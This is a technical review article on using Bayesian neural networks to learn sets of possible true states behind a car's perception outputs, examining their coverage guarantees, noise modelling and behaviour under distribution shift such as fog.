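# Bayesian neural networks for uncertainty sets around perception outputs, and their coverage in unseen scenarios

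## Perception errors and the set of states behind an observation

In automated cars and drones, a perception module (the sensors and the algorithms that process their signals) turns a camera image or laser scan into a few estimates, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. A controller uses these estimates to set throttle, brake and steering. The estimates can be wrong, and the size of the error changes with weather, light and the vehicle's own position. One way to handle these errors is to attach to each estimate a set of true states that could have produced it, and to choose commands that are safe for all of them. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values, can learn such sets from recorded pairs of estimates and true values. The sets' value for safety depends on how often they contain the true state, especially in conditions missing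 from the recorded data.

### One car, in clear weather and in fog

Take a car that follows another on a highway. Its true state x includes the distance to the lead car, along with speeds, heading and position in the lane. The environment e covers the outside conditions that affect the sensors, such as fog, rain and lighting. At each time step the perception module h produces an output y = h(x, e). The controller g converts y into a command, and the physics of the car, f, determines the next state from the current state and the command. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole loop in one line:

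xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

In their system, two neural networks, one for vehicles and one for lane markings, work with a depth camera to reduce each image to a perception output of three numbers: the distance to the lead car, the offset from the lane centre and the heading angle. One can plot estimated distance against true distance, but cannot list all the images that correspond to a true distance of 20 metres.

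When the lead car is 20 metres away in clear weather, the perception module estimates 20 metres, the controller brakes, and the gap widens. In fog, the module might estimate the same distance as 30 metres. The controller then holds its speed, the gap shrinks, and the module makes its next estimate from a worse state.

Fog lowers visibility and image contrast (*Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, 2026), and its effect depends on the object's distance, so x and e jointly affect the image. Among the weather factors in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), fog density and the height of the sun had the largest effect on detecting and locating objects. Errors can also change from one frame to the next. In a sequence with simulated fog and low light from *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under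 Adverse Weather* (2026), a detector found the nearest parked vehicle in one frame and missed it in the next two. In that study, detection switched between meeting and failing the study's standard in 11% of consecutive frame pairs in clear conditions and in 17% with fog added.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists nine crashes involving Tesla's camera-only driver assistance in reduced visibility, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each of those the system had lost track of the lead vehicle or never detected it. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the system's maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Those distances would show part of how h depends on e in the notation above.

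### Perception contracts

Engineers have good methods for proving a controller safe when its inputs are exact. Such a proof typically uses a control invariant set R. Every state in R is safe, and from each one some command keeps the next state in R. Miao and colleagues assume a controller that keeps the car in R when perception is perfect, so any failure comes from h. The proof then lacks a specification of h.

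A perception contract supplies one. Fix the set R and a range E of environments, which Miao and colleagues leave to domain experts to choose. A perception contract is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of outputs and meets two conditions:

- **Conformance:** for every x in R and every e in E, the output h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every x in R and every y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) lies in R.

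Conformance and correctness together imply safety by induction. If the car starts in R, the first output is in M(x) by conformance, so the next state is in R by correctness. The same argument then applies at each later step.

Conformance and correctness are hard to achieve together. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Refining Perception Contracts* that an engineer can make a module conform as closely as desired by enlarging M, but that a large M may be useless for proving anything about the system. If M(x) contains every possible output, conformance is trivial, but correctness requires a controller that stays safe whatever output it receives.

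### From the contract to its preimage

A contract runs from truth to output. That direction suits an offline proof, which can range over all true states. A car on the road receives y and has no access to x, so it cannot look up M(x). It needs the reverse map, the preimage of the contract:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

The state set is the set of true states for which y is a permitted output. A small table with invented numbers shows how to find it. Suppose only three distances and two kinds of weather are possible, and M(x) is the set of readings that occur at distance x.

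| True distance x | Reading in clear weather | Reading in fog | M(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20 m | 30 m | {20, 30} |
| 30 m | 30 m | 36 m | {30, 36} |
| 40 m | 40 m | 50 m | {40, 50} |

Suppose the module returns 30. In the last column, 30 belongs to M(20) and M(30) but not to M(40), so M⁻¹(30) = {20, 30}. The lead car is either 30 metres away on a clear day or 20 metres away in fog. A cautious controller acts as if the distance were 20. Each of the other readings is possible at only one distance. A missed detection also has a preimage, which contains every distance at which the module can miss a car, plus the empty road.

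The property that makes the set useful has a two-line proof. Let x ∈ R be the true state, let e ∈ E, and let y = h(x, e).

1. Since h conforms to M, y ∈ M(x).
2. By the definition of the preimage, x ∈ M⁻¹(y).

Miao and colleagues state this result for any output the module can produce. However, their definition requires conformance only for states in R, so the proof covers a car only while it is still inside R.

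The proof does not use correctness, so the state set can be used at runtime even when no contract exists. Suppose that at 20 metres the car must brake to stay in R, and that the controller brakes only for readings below 25. The foggy reading of 30 then breaks correctness. Deleting 30 from M(20) would restore correctness but break conformance, so no contract exists for this module, this controller and these two kinds of weather. The state set {20, 30} still contains the true distance, and a controller that acts on the shortest distance in the set brakes in time. Miao and colleagues' safety theorem for their corrected controller also relies on conformance, not correctness, although they call M a "contract" throughout.

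Enlarging M preserves the inclusion but makes the sets less useful. If an engineer padded M(40) to include 30, the state set for that reading would grow to {20, 30, 40}. At the extreme, the set would contain every state, which gives zero error but is of no use to a controller. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, therefore penalize the volume of their sets during training.

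### Full conformance and coverage

The proof needs full conformance, which means conformance for every state and every environment in the stated range. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, hold that nobody can prove this for a camera-based system, because no formal description exists of which images correspond to which true state. Conformance in such systems can therefore only be tested.

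Testing gives a weaker quantity, coverage, which is the fraction or probability of cases in which the set contains the true state. Sun and colleagues define the error of a set-valued map as the probability that the set misses the true state, which is one minus coverage. Nominal coverage is the coverage a method aims for, such as 95%. The state x is in M⁻¹(y) exactly when the output y is in M(x), so the fraction of outputs that fall inside M(x) equals the coverage of the preimage M⁻¹(y) on the same cases.

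No amount of sampling alone turns a high score into full conformance. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the gap between a measured and a true frequency. For a fixed map and n independent samples with a measured rate p̂, the true rate p satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 samples, all inside M, and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 96%. A sharper calculation for the case of no misses gives 99.7%, which still leaves room for a rare and dangerous miss. Both figures apply only to the distribution the samples came from. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) warn against reading such a fraction as a probability that the system is safe without knowing how the test distribution relates to the states and environments of actual use.

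An average can also hide where the misses occur. Suppose 900 of 1,000 readings come from clear weather and 100 from fog, and the sets contain the truth in 891 of the clear cases and 59 of the foggy ones. Marginal coverage, the average over all cases, is 95%, but the sets miss the truth in 41 of the 100 foggy cases. Conditional coverage is a much stronger requirement because it requires the nominal rate at each input. Such uneven errors are common. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of camera images that blur at high speed and laser beams that reflect badly at certain orientations, and computes separate error bounds for separate regions of the state space.

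When the input is only y, even conditional coverage does not guarantee coverage in every situation that can produce y. If clear-weather cases outnumber foggy ones by 19 to 1 at the earlier reading of 30, the set {30} has 95% coverage at that reading but misses the true state every time there is fog.

The same reading illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Given only y = 30, recording more drives would not remove the doubt between 20 and 30 metres. This is aleatoric uncertainty, variation in the outcome that persists even when the model is known. A fog sensor would remove it here, so whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what the model receives as input. If nobody had recorded any foggy drives at 40 metres, it would also be uncertain what the module returns in those conditions. This is epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty about the model itself, which more data reduces.

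### Exchangeability and distribution shift

Some methods do guarantee marginal coverage if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. One such method, conformal prediction, records the module's error in, say, 99 held-out calibration cases and sorts the errors by size. If the new error is exchangeable with these, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error with probability at least 95%. The state set contains all distances within that error of the estimate. In general, with N errors and a permitted miss rate α, Geng and colleagues give the rank as (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

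The argument doesn't require a model of the camera, but it does require the new case to resemble the old ones. Successive frames of one drive fit this requirement poorly because each depends on the last. Geng and colleagues describe a common workaround that divides the permitted miss rate among the T time steps. For 95% coverage over a drive of 100 steps, each step then needs 99.95% coverage, which makes the sets too wide to be practical. Newer methods treat the whole drive as a single case.

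Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers collected the data and those in which the system operates. Suppose the module returns 30 when the lead car is 40 metres away in snow, a condition not in the table. The state set is still {20, 30}, which does not contain the true distance. The two-line proof is still valid, but it gives no guarantee in snow because E does not include snow. Similarly, conformal prediction based on 99 errors from clear days gives no guarantee for a foggy day.

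In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) observe that research on perception contracts had not examined what happens when visual conditions differ from those the model was built on. The nearest exception is perhaps the study by Sun and colleagues, who changed the perception module's settings after training but not the scene in front of the camera.

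### From lane keeping to runtime use

The idea was first used for verification. In 2021 Hsieh and colleagues studied a lane-keeping car and a robot that follows rows of crops. They could not specify what a neural network should return for each image, so they worked backwards from a requirement they could specify, such as the car staying in its lane. They used linear regression on recorded data to find the centre of each set of outputs, then an optimizer to make the set as large as safety allowed. Outputs inside the sets were therefore safe by construction, but how often the network's outputs fell inside them had to be measured. Under some conditions over 90% did, while in other parts of the state space the match was poor.

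Astorga and colleagues coined the term "perception contract" in 2023 and wrote the contracts as decision trees. One program proposes a tree that fits the recorded pairs, and another checks whether the tree preserves the safety invariant and returns a counterexample if not. The permitted error depends on the state, so the estimate can be less accurate when a car is in the middle of its lane than when it is at the edge. Li and colleagues then applied perception contracts to simulated aircraft landing and drone racing. They used data to set the size of each set, aiming for a chosen conformance rate, and narrowed the range of environments until the system met its requirement or they found a counterexample.

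All of these contracts take the true state as their input. Astorga and colleagues proposed checking them during operation, but only in places with enough extra sensors to measure the true state. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reversed the direction for a quadcopter landing on a pad. Their "inverse perception contract" takes the pad's estimated position and the quadcopter's own state, and returns an ellipsoid meant to contain the true position with high probability.

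Miao and colleagues make the same reversal for the car-following problem. They define the preimage through M, as above, but train a Bayesian neural network to return the state set directly from y instead of computing it from a verified contract, which they describe as a complex task. They concede that a set learned this way may not conform.

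## Training a Bayesian neural network to return a set of states

Miao and colleagues learn the state set by regression from a perception output y to the state x and environment e that produced it. Their network returns a sample of predictions instead of a single one.

### From recorded drives to a set of samples

The training data come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that always provides the car's true state. Miao and colleagues ran a safe controller for three hours through 20 weather settings and three lane shapes (curving left, curving right and straight). They kept about 5,000 pairs, roughly one every two seconds, each with the perception output y as the input and the true state and environment, (x, e), as the label. They trained on 80% of the pairs and used the rest for validation. If the pairs divide evenly, each combination of weather and lane shape has about 67 training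 examples, which is not many for learning how heavy fog affects distance estimates at every range.

An ordinary network fitted to these pairs returns a single state for each y, even when several states can produce that y. In Miao and colleagues' Bayesian network, the weights θ have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and training adjusts μ and Σ. The network has three hidden layers of 32, 128 and 16 units. With three inputs, it has 6,416 weights and biases up to the last hidden layer. If each has its own mean and standard deviation, training must estimate 12,832 parameters from 4,000 pairs. They trained for 3,000 passes over the data, in batches of 32 pairs, with a learning rate of 0.01.

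In operation, the method builds a state set in four steps:

1. The perception module returns an output y.
2. The method draws one set of weights from N(μ, Σ) and runs the network on y, which gives one candidate pair (x̂, ê).
3. It repeats the draw N times.
4. It drops ê from every pair and keeps the N states x̂ as M⁻¹(y).

Dropping ê needs no further calculation, because the x-parts of joint samples are samples of x. Miao and colleagues write that they keep e as a label during training because it increases accuracy. However, the weather is never an input, so anything the network returns about fog is derived from the distance, lane offset and heading angle in y.

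The construction predates the 2026 arXiv paper. Miao (2024), in *Safe autonomy*, a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, describes the same two-step method and gives the same main result for its driving simulations. Miao and colleagues also had an anonymised draft on Miao's website, listed as a working paper, before they posted the paper to arXiv in September 2026. The posted version has the same construction, data and settings as the draft, and adds that other architectures are worth exploring.

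### The training loss

Let D be the training pairs and p(θ) the prior, a distribution over the weights before any data. Bayes' rule gives the distribution after the data, the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator is an integral over all possible values of more than 6,000 weights, which nobody can compute exactly. Variational training instead chooses a simple distribution q(θ), here N(μ, Σ), and moves it as close to the posterior as it can. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of ln q(θ) minus the log of the other distribution. This is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, which Miao and colleagues cite for their training method, derive the loss by substituting Bayes' rule into the divergence:

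KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)) = E_q[ln q(θ) − ln p(θ) − ln p(D | θ)] + ln p(D)

= KL(q ‖ p(θ)) − E_q[ln p(D | θ)] + ln p(D)

The last term does not depend on μ or Σ, so training can ignore it and minimize

F(μ, Σ) = −E_q[ln p(D | θ)] + KL(q ‖ p(θ))

The first term measures how badly the sampled networks fit the data. If the labels scatter around the network's output with Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ², it is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The second term keeps the weights near the prior. For one weight with mean m and standard deviation s, and a prior centred on zero with standard deviation s₀, it equals

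KL = ln(s₀/s) + (s² + m²)/(2s₀²) − ½

*Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the m² term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The logarithmic term grows without limit as s approaches zero, which stops the weights from becoming fixed numbers.

Miao and colleagues print this loss with a minus sign before the KL term in both the draft and the posted version, but the sign is almost certainly a misprint. The printed loss has no minimum, because as every s shrinks to zero, the data term approaches the error of an ordinary network while the subtracted KL term decreases without bound. Training on it would collapse the N samples to one point, yet Miao and colleagues plot state sets of visible width. They also say the KL term keeps the weights from drifting away from a normal distribution, which it does only with a plus sign. The same formula also swaps the network's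 input and label. It compares a prediction made from (x, e) with y, although the network takes y as input at runtime.

The formula uses a prior of N(0, 1), but the experiments use N(0, 0.3). Anyone reproducing the sets has to settle which prior to use and whether 0.3 is a standard deviation or a variance. The weight-decay term is 11 times stronger than under N(0, 1) if 0.3 is a standard deviation, and about three times stronger if it is a variance.

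Blundell and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss by sampling. For each weight, they draw a standard normal number ε, set the weight to m + sε, run the usual backpropagation and update m and s. When training goes batch by batch, each batch should include only its share of the KL term, which is 1/125 for 4,000 pairs in batches of 32. Code that adds the whole KL term to every batch counts it 125 times per pass through the data, which holds the weights closer to the prior and typically makes the samples spread more widely. Miao and colleagues do not describe how they weight the KL term, so the width of their sets may depend partly on this choice.

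### From N points to a region

Read literally, the set in step 4 is N separate sampled states. The true distance is a continuous quantity, so the set has zero probability of containing it. The paper's plots show a shaded band around the estimates, so Miao and colleagues must have used some rule to fill the gaps between samples, but they do not give the rule or the value of N.

For a single quantity such as distance, one natural rule is to take the range from the lowest sample to the highest. Its coverage has a simple formula if the true value and the N samples are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Put all N + 1 values in order. The true value is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 positions, and it lies outside the range only if it comes first or last. The coverage is therefore

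1 − 2/(N + 1) = (N − 1)/(N + 1)

This gives a nominal coverage of 0.905 for 20 samples and 0.980 for 100. A nominal coverage of 95% requires 39 samples. The result does not depend on the shape of the distribution, and the samples only need to be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence.

N therefore controls nominal coverage as well as computing time. For Gaussian samples, the expected range is about 3.7 standard deviations with 20 samples and 5.0 with 100, and it keeps growing slowly as N rises.

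A controller that uses only the gap ahead could take the lower end of the range. The true distance falls below the lowest of N samples with probability 1/(N + 1), so the one-sided coverage is 0.952 for 20 samples and 0.990 for 100. Coverage is lower for a set that must contain the distance, the lane offset and the heading angle together. If the three are independent given y, a box made of their ranges contains all three values with probability 0.741 for 20 samples and 0.942 for 100.

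### Noise that weight samples leave out

The formula requires the samples and the true state to come from the same distribution, but the construction as printed does not appear to meet this condition. Once the method has drawn a set of weights, the network's output for a given y is fixed, so all the spread among the N samples is epistemic. The samples leave out the aleatoric part, which exists because different distances and weather can produce the same y, even in a simulator with no randomness.

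Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, write the predictive variance as a sum of the two parts. In the notation used here,

Var(x | y) ≈ σ² + variance of f_θ(y) over the weight draws

where f_θ is the network with weights θ. The second part vanishes when every draw gives the same output, while σ² stays. Blundell and colleagues likewise define a prediction as an average of the full distributions p(x | y, θ), noise included, and not as a collection of network outputs. The N samples in the printed construction have only the second part.

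Suppose that, for a given y, the true distance has a standard deviation of 1 metre around its mean, and that uncertainty in the weights gives the estimate of that mean a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A nominal 95% interval built from the weight uncertainty alone extends 1.96 × 0.1 = 0.196 metres either side of its centre. The true distance differs from that centre with a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.1²) = 1.005 metres, so the interval contains it only about 15% of the time. The full range of 100 weight samples is about half a metre wide and contains the true distance about 20% of the time, whereas the formula would have given 98%.

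More data makes this failure worse. If extra drives reduce the uncertainty about the mean to 0.01 metres, the interval becomes ten times narrower and its coverage falls to about 1.6%.

The error is easiest to see when one reading can correspond to two true distances, as with the earlier reading of 30 metres, where the object is 30 metres away in clear weather or 20 in fog. If both distances are equally common in the training data, a network trained on squared error learns their average, 25 metres. As the data accumulate, the predictions from its weight samples gather around 25 metres, and the resulting set excludes both possible distances.

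The sets in the experiments may not have had this fault. Miao and colleagues do not specify the data loss, and their code may add noise that the formulas omit. Their sets contained the truth in 91.2% of test cases, far above the 15% in the example. This could be because the noise was small, the uncertainty about the weights was large, or an overweighted KL term happened to widen the samples. In the last case, the width would come from a training setting and would match the real scatter at a particular y only by chance.

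### Restoring the noise

The usual repair gives the network a second output. For each y and each draw of weights it returns a mean m and a variance v, and the data loss for a true value x becomes

(x − m)²/(2v) + ½ ln v

The recorded pairs need no labels for uncertainty. Predicting a small variance where errors are large increases the first term of the loss, and predicting a large variance everywhere increases the second. Kendall and Gal train the network to return ln v instead of v, which keeps v positive and avoids division by zero.

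The method now samples the state by drawing the weights, computing m and v, and then drawing x from N(m, v). The range formula applies to these samples to the extent that the learned distribution is right. Alternatively, one can skip the last draw and get the total variance by adding the average of the predicted variances to the variance of the predicted means. In the one-metre example, this gives a standard deviation of 1.005 metres, an interval that extends about 1.97 metres on each side of the mean, and the intended 95% coverage.

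This is current practice. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, build their variational networks this way, with 100 weight samples and an interval of 1.96 total standard deviations on each side of the mean. Work on perception and control used the idea before the Miao construction. The state estimator in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* is a Gaussian process, which puts a distribution directly over functions. It has input-dependent noise and returns a high-confidence set for the actual state given the perceived one.

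Yet Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, write that researchers often train Bayesian networks without aleatoric uncertainty, or with the same noise level at every input. They trace part of the difficulty of learning the variance to the gradient. If r is the error x − m, the loss changes with the variance v at the rate (v − r²)/(2v²). With an error of half a metre, this rate is −1,200 at a variance of 0.01, about 0.4 at a variance of 1 and 0.005 at a variance of 100. Training therefore takes very large steps when the predicted variance is too small and very small steps when it is too large. The corresponding rates for the logarithm of the variance are −12, 0.4 and 0.5, which are much easier to handle, but Yi and Bessa still obtained better results by not learning the mean and the variance at the same time.

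Yi and Bessa's procedure has three steps. First, an ordinary network learns the mean. With that mean fixed, a separate network learns the noise variance by fitting a Gamma distribution to the squared errors. Squared errors follow this distribution when the noise is Gaussian and the mean is correct, and the distribution's average is the noise variance. Finally, a Bayesian network learns a new mean and its uncertainty, with the noise variance fixed. The last two steps can alternate, and Yi and Bessa keep the round under which the training data are most probable. The procedure depends on the first network's errors reflecting the actual noise. If that network memorized its 4,000 training pairs, its errors would be too small, and the variance network would underestimate the noise.

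A single variance still describes two separate possibilities poorly. For the reading of 30 metres, with both distances equally common, the best Gaussian has mean 25 and standard deviation 5. Its 95% interval runs from about 15 to 35 metres, which contains both true distances along with many that cannot occur. If clear-weather cases outnumber foggy ones by 19 to 1, the mean moves to 29.5 and the standard deviation shrinks to about 2.2. The interval then runs from about 25 to 34 metres and excludes the foggy case at 20 metres.

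A mixture output handles this better. The network returns several means and variances, each with a probability, and the data loss is the negative logarithm of the combined density at the true value. With enough data, the 19-to-1 case would give one component near 30 metres with probability 0.95 and another near 20 metres with probability 0.05. A region built from these components can have two pieces, and it still includes distances near 20 metres when the controller uses a coverage level above 95%.

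### Dependence on the states visited in training

Even a network with perfectly modelled noise learns something other than the preimage. It learns p(x | y), the distribution of true states among the recorded cases with output y. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) p(x)

The factor p(y | x) describes the perception module, averaged over the weather in the recordings. The factor p(x) describes where the car drove. The preimage does not depend on p(x), so how often the car visited a state does not affect whether that state belongs to the preimage.

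Suppose the recordings contain 99 clear-weather cases at 30 metres for each foggy case at 20, all with a reading of 30. The preimage is still {20, 30}, but the learned distribution gives the shorter distance a probability of 1%. A perfect mixture network would include at least one sample near 20 metres in 63% of sets with N = 100 and in 18% of sets with N = 20. If the recordings contained the two cases equally often, nearly every set would include both distances. The perception module is the same in both datasets, so the difference comes entirely from how often each case was recorded.

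This is a particular problem for car following. Miao and colleagues recorded their pairs with a safe controller, which brakes before the gap becomes short, so very short gaps in heavy fog are probably scarce in the training data. A car enters these states when fog makes it overestimate the gap and its controller fails to brake. The distribution p(x) in such a drive differs from the one in the recordings, and the learned set is likely to omit short distances when the gap is actually short.

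Using p(x | y) is still a reasonable engineering choice. If later drives encounter states and weather in the same proportions as the recordings, a 95% region of p(x | y) has 95% coverage, and it can be much smaller than the preimage. Smaller sets cause less needless braking. A full preimage includes states that are possible but almost never occur, and a controller that always acts on the worst of them may hardly move. However, Miao and colleagues' safety theorem assumes the full preimage.

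Engineers can reduce the dependence by choosing which states to record. A simulator can place the lead car at any distance in any weather, so the training data could have equal numbers of short and long gaps. Engineers can also learn the forward map from (x, e) to y and then search for the states that could explain an observed y. This takes more computation at runtime, but the answer no longer depends directly on how often the car visited each state, provided the recordings contain enough examples of each. Minimizing Miao and colleagues' misprinted loss, which has (x, e) as the input and y as the target, would fit this forward map. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* instead uses an adaptive sampling algorithm that improves the state estimator and the controller together.

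### Changes that the perception output does not show

The network's only input is y, so the same y always gives the same distribution of states. If the module returns 30 metres in clear weather and again in fog, with the same lane offset and heading angle, the two sets differ only because the draws are random. Fog can widen the set only by changing y to a value with more scatter in the training data.

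Epistemic uncertainty does not remove this limit. A Bayesian network's samples may spread out when its input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a reading of 200 metres when no recorded reading exceeded 80. But if a car 40 metres away in snow gives a reading of 30, the samples spread no more than they would for any other reading of 30. The network receives only the reading, not the unfamiliar image, and its training data contains thousands of readings of 30.

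Kendall and Gal's networks receive the whole image. When a network estimates depth from a picture, they expect it to be confident for a richly textured scene and very uncertain for a blank wall. A second network that received only the estimated depth, say 4 metres, could not tell which scene it came from. Kendall and Gal also cite the fatal crash of May 2016, in which the perception system of a car with driver assistance confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. Uncertainty computed from the image might have given a warning, but uncertainty computed from the output y alone probably would not have, because an output that indicates an empty road is one of the most ordinary values of y.

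Lawal and colleagues use the term "conditional shift" for the general problem in which inputs look as they did in training but their relation to the target has changed. One of their datasets comes from a low-cost air-quality sensor on a city road in Italy. They train on readings from before 1 December 2004 and test on later ones. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fall outside the earlier range, but winter weather and the ageing of the sensor changed how the readings relate to carbon monoxide. A method that looks for unusual inputs would find few in such data, which is why Lawal and colleagues consider conditional shift harder to detect than readings outside the training range.

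The remedy is to give the network more of the information available to the perception module. The object detector attaches a confidence score to each vehicle, and Miao and colleagues note that the score for a nearby vehicle is lower in their simulated rain and fog, but their y does not include it. Adding this score, a measure of image contrast, or a fog sensor reading would let the set widen even when the distance estimate stays the same. Each added input needs training data across its range, so the 67 examples per combination of weather and lane would have to cover confidence and contrast as well as distance.

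## Theory: when a Bayesian set has the coverage it states

A 95% credible set is a set to which the posterior assigns probability 0.95. Its coverage is also 95% if the prior and likelihood are right and the posterior is exact. In *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues distinguish the true distribution of outcomes, the prediction of an exact Bayesian network and the prediction of the approximate network that training produces. A wrong prior or likelihood makes the exact network's prediction differ from the true distribution, and approximate training adds further error.

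### Coverage averaged over the prior

Suppose that nature draws the weights θ from the prior, generates the training pairs D from the likelihood, and then generates a new pair (x, y) with the same weights. An analyst who knows the prior and the likelihood computes p(x | y, D) exactly and returns a set C(y, D) that holds 95% of it. Then C(y, D) contains x with probability 0.95:

1. By Bayes' rule, p(x | y, D) is the actual distribution of x among all cases with this output and these training data.
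2. Once y and D are known, C is fixed, so P(x ∈ C | y, D) = 0.95.
3. Averaging over y and D leaves 0.95.

*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) gives the result for any quantity computed from the parameters and any rule for choosing the region. The second step holds at each y, so it gives coverage conditional on y as well as marginal coverage.

Coverage alone does not make a set useful. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) points out that an analyst who ignores the data and returns the prior passes the same coverage test. If 95% of distances lie between 5 and 95 metres, returning the set "5 to 95 metres" for every reading gives 95% coverage but does not help in deciding when to brake.

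*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) uses the result to check software. The method is to draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them, fit the model and see where the drawn parameters fall within the posterior. A failure reveals a fault in the computation, but the check doesn't test how well the model describes real camera data, because it uses only data simulated from the model.

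### Coverage for one fixed truth

This result averages coverage over hypothetical perception modules whose errors follow the prior, but a car has only one module. Frequentist coverage is how often the set contains a fixed truth over repeated datasets, and it can differ widely from that average.

A model that Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, use as a test case makes the difference easy to calculate. Let b be the module's average overestimate in fog, in metres, with prior N(0, 1). One recorded error r has distribution N(b, 1). The posterior is N(r/2, ½), so the 95% interval is r/2 ± 1.39. It contains b when (r − b) is within 2.77 of b, which gives these frequencies:

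| True overestimate b | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 99.4% |
| 1 m | 96.2% |
| 2 m | 78.0% |
| 3 m | 41.0% |

Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 95%. Coverage above 95% near the centre of the prior, which *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) also describes, offsets coverage below 95% in the tails. The interval's width does not depend on r, so it does not indicate whether b is in a tail. If the prior assigns very low probability to large errors in fog, coverage is lowest in the fog that causes them.

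With one parameter, more data brings coverage close to the stated level. At b = 3, coverage rises to 94.1% with 100 recorded errors and 94.9% with 1,000. With n recorded errors, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) credits Hartigan with proving this rate for credible intervals in general in 1966. Coverage improves because, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a Gaussian under regularity conditions. The Gaussian is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate and has covariance I⁻¹/n, where I is the information in one observation. In the limit, the prior has no effect and credible intervals become ordinary confidence intervals.

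Neural networks do not meet the usual conditions. Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged, so the posterior over the weights has many equal peaks. The weights also often outnumber the data, as they do in Miao and colleagues' network. Lee, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR*, analyse a simpler model, linear regression with many coefficients and a signal too weak for the data ever to outweigh the prior. The coverage of their 95% interval, averaged over the true coefficients, tends to 95% if the prior matches the distribution of those coefficients, and generally to another value if it does not. Even with the right prior, coverage for one fixed set of coefficients does not tend to 95%.

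More data does not fix a wrong likelihood either. Let V be the curvature of the average log-likelihood at its peak and J the variance of its gradient. *Variational bagging* (2025) contrasts the posterior covariance, which tends to V⁻¹/n, with the "sandwich" covariance V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, which describes the estimate's actual spread. If the model assumes a noise variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, then V = 1 and J = 4. A 95% interval is then half as wide as it should be and has 67% coverage, however large n is. The same happens if the noise variance is right but the recordings contain each error four times and the model treats the copies as independent. Errors in recordings taken two seconds apart on one drive may well be correlated, though they are not exact copies.

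### What is proved for neural networks

A network estimates a whole curve, and the coverage of credible sets for curves depends on the prior even in large samples. *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (Szabó et al., 2013) summarises earlier work in which these sets typically have good coverage if the prior favours curves rougher than the true one. If the prior favours smoother curves, the sets can be far too small and have zero coverage. A smooth prior flattens sharp features of the curve, and the posterior's spread does not account for the resulting bias. This matters for perception because a module's error can jump at the distance where its detector stops detecting the car.

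*Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (Wang and Ročková, 2020) proves valid coverage for neural networks when the set is for a linear or quadratic summary of the curve, such as its average over all inputs. A controller needs the curve's value at the current reading, which these summaries do not provide.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, Franssen and Szabó (2022) construct a credible set for the whole regression curve. They train an ordinary network on one half of the data, remove its last layer and treat the outputs of the remaining layers as fixed features. They then put a prior on new last-layer weights and compute the posterior from the other half. The credible set is a ball of curves around an estimate such as the posterior mean, measuring distance by the root mean squared difference over all inputs.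 They prove that the ball has high coverage as the number of data pairs n grows, but only after they multiply its radius by a constant times (ln n)³, which is about 570 for 4,000 pairs. The proof also assumes that the smoothness of the true curve and the noise variance are known, that the inputs are uniformly distributed, and that training finds a nearly optimal sparse network with nearly uncorrelated features.

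The simulations required a smaller factor than the theorem's, but some inflation was essential. For both test curves and at every sample size from 1,000 to 50,000, the uninflated balls contained the true curve in none of 1,000 runs. Multiplying the radius by ln n gave coverage between 93% and 100%. Multiplying it by √(ln n) was unreliable because coverage for one curve fell from 83% at the smallest sample size to 0.3% at the largest.

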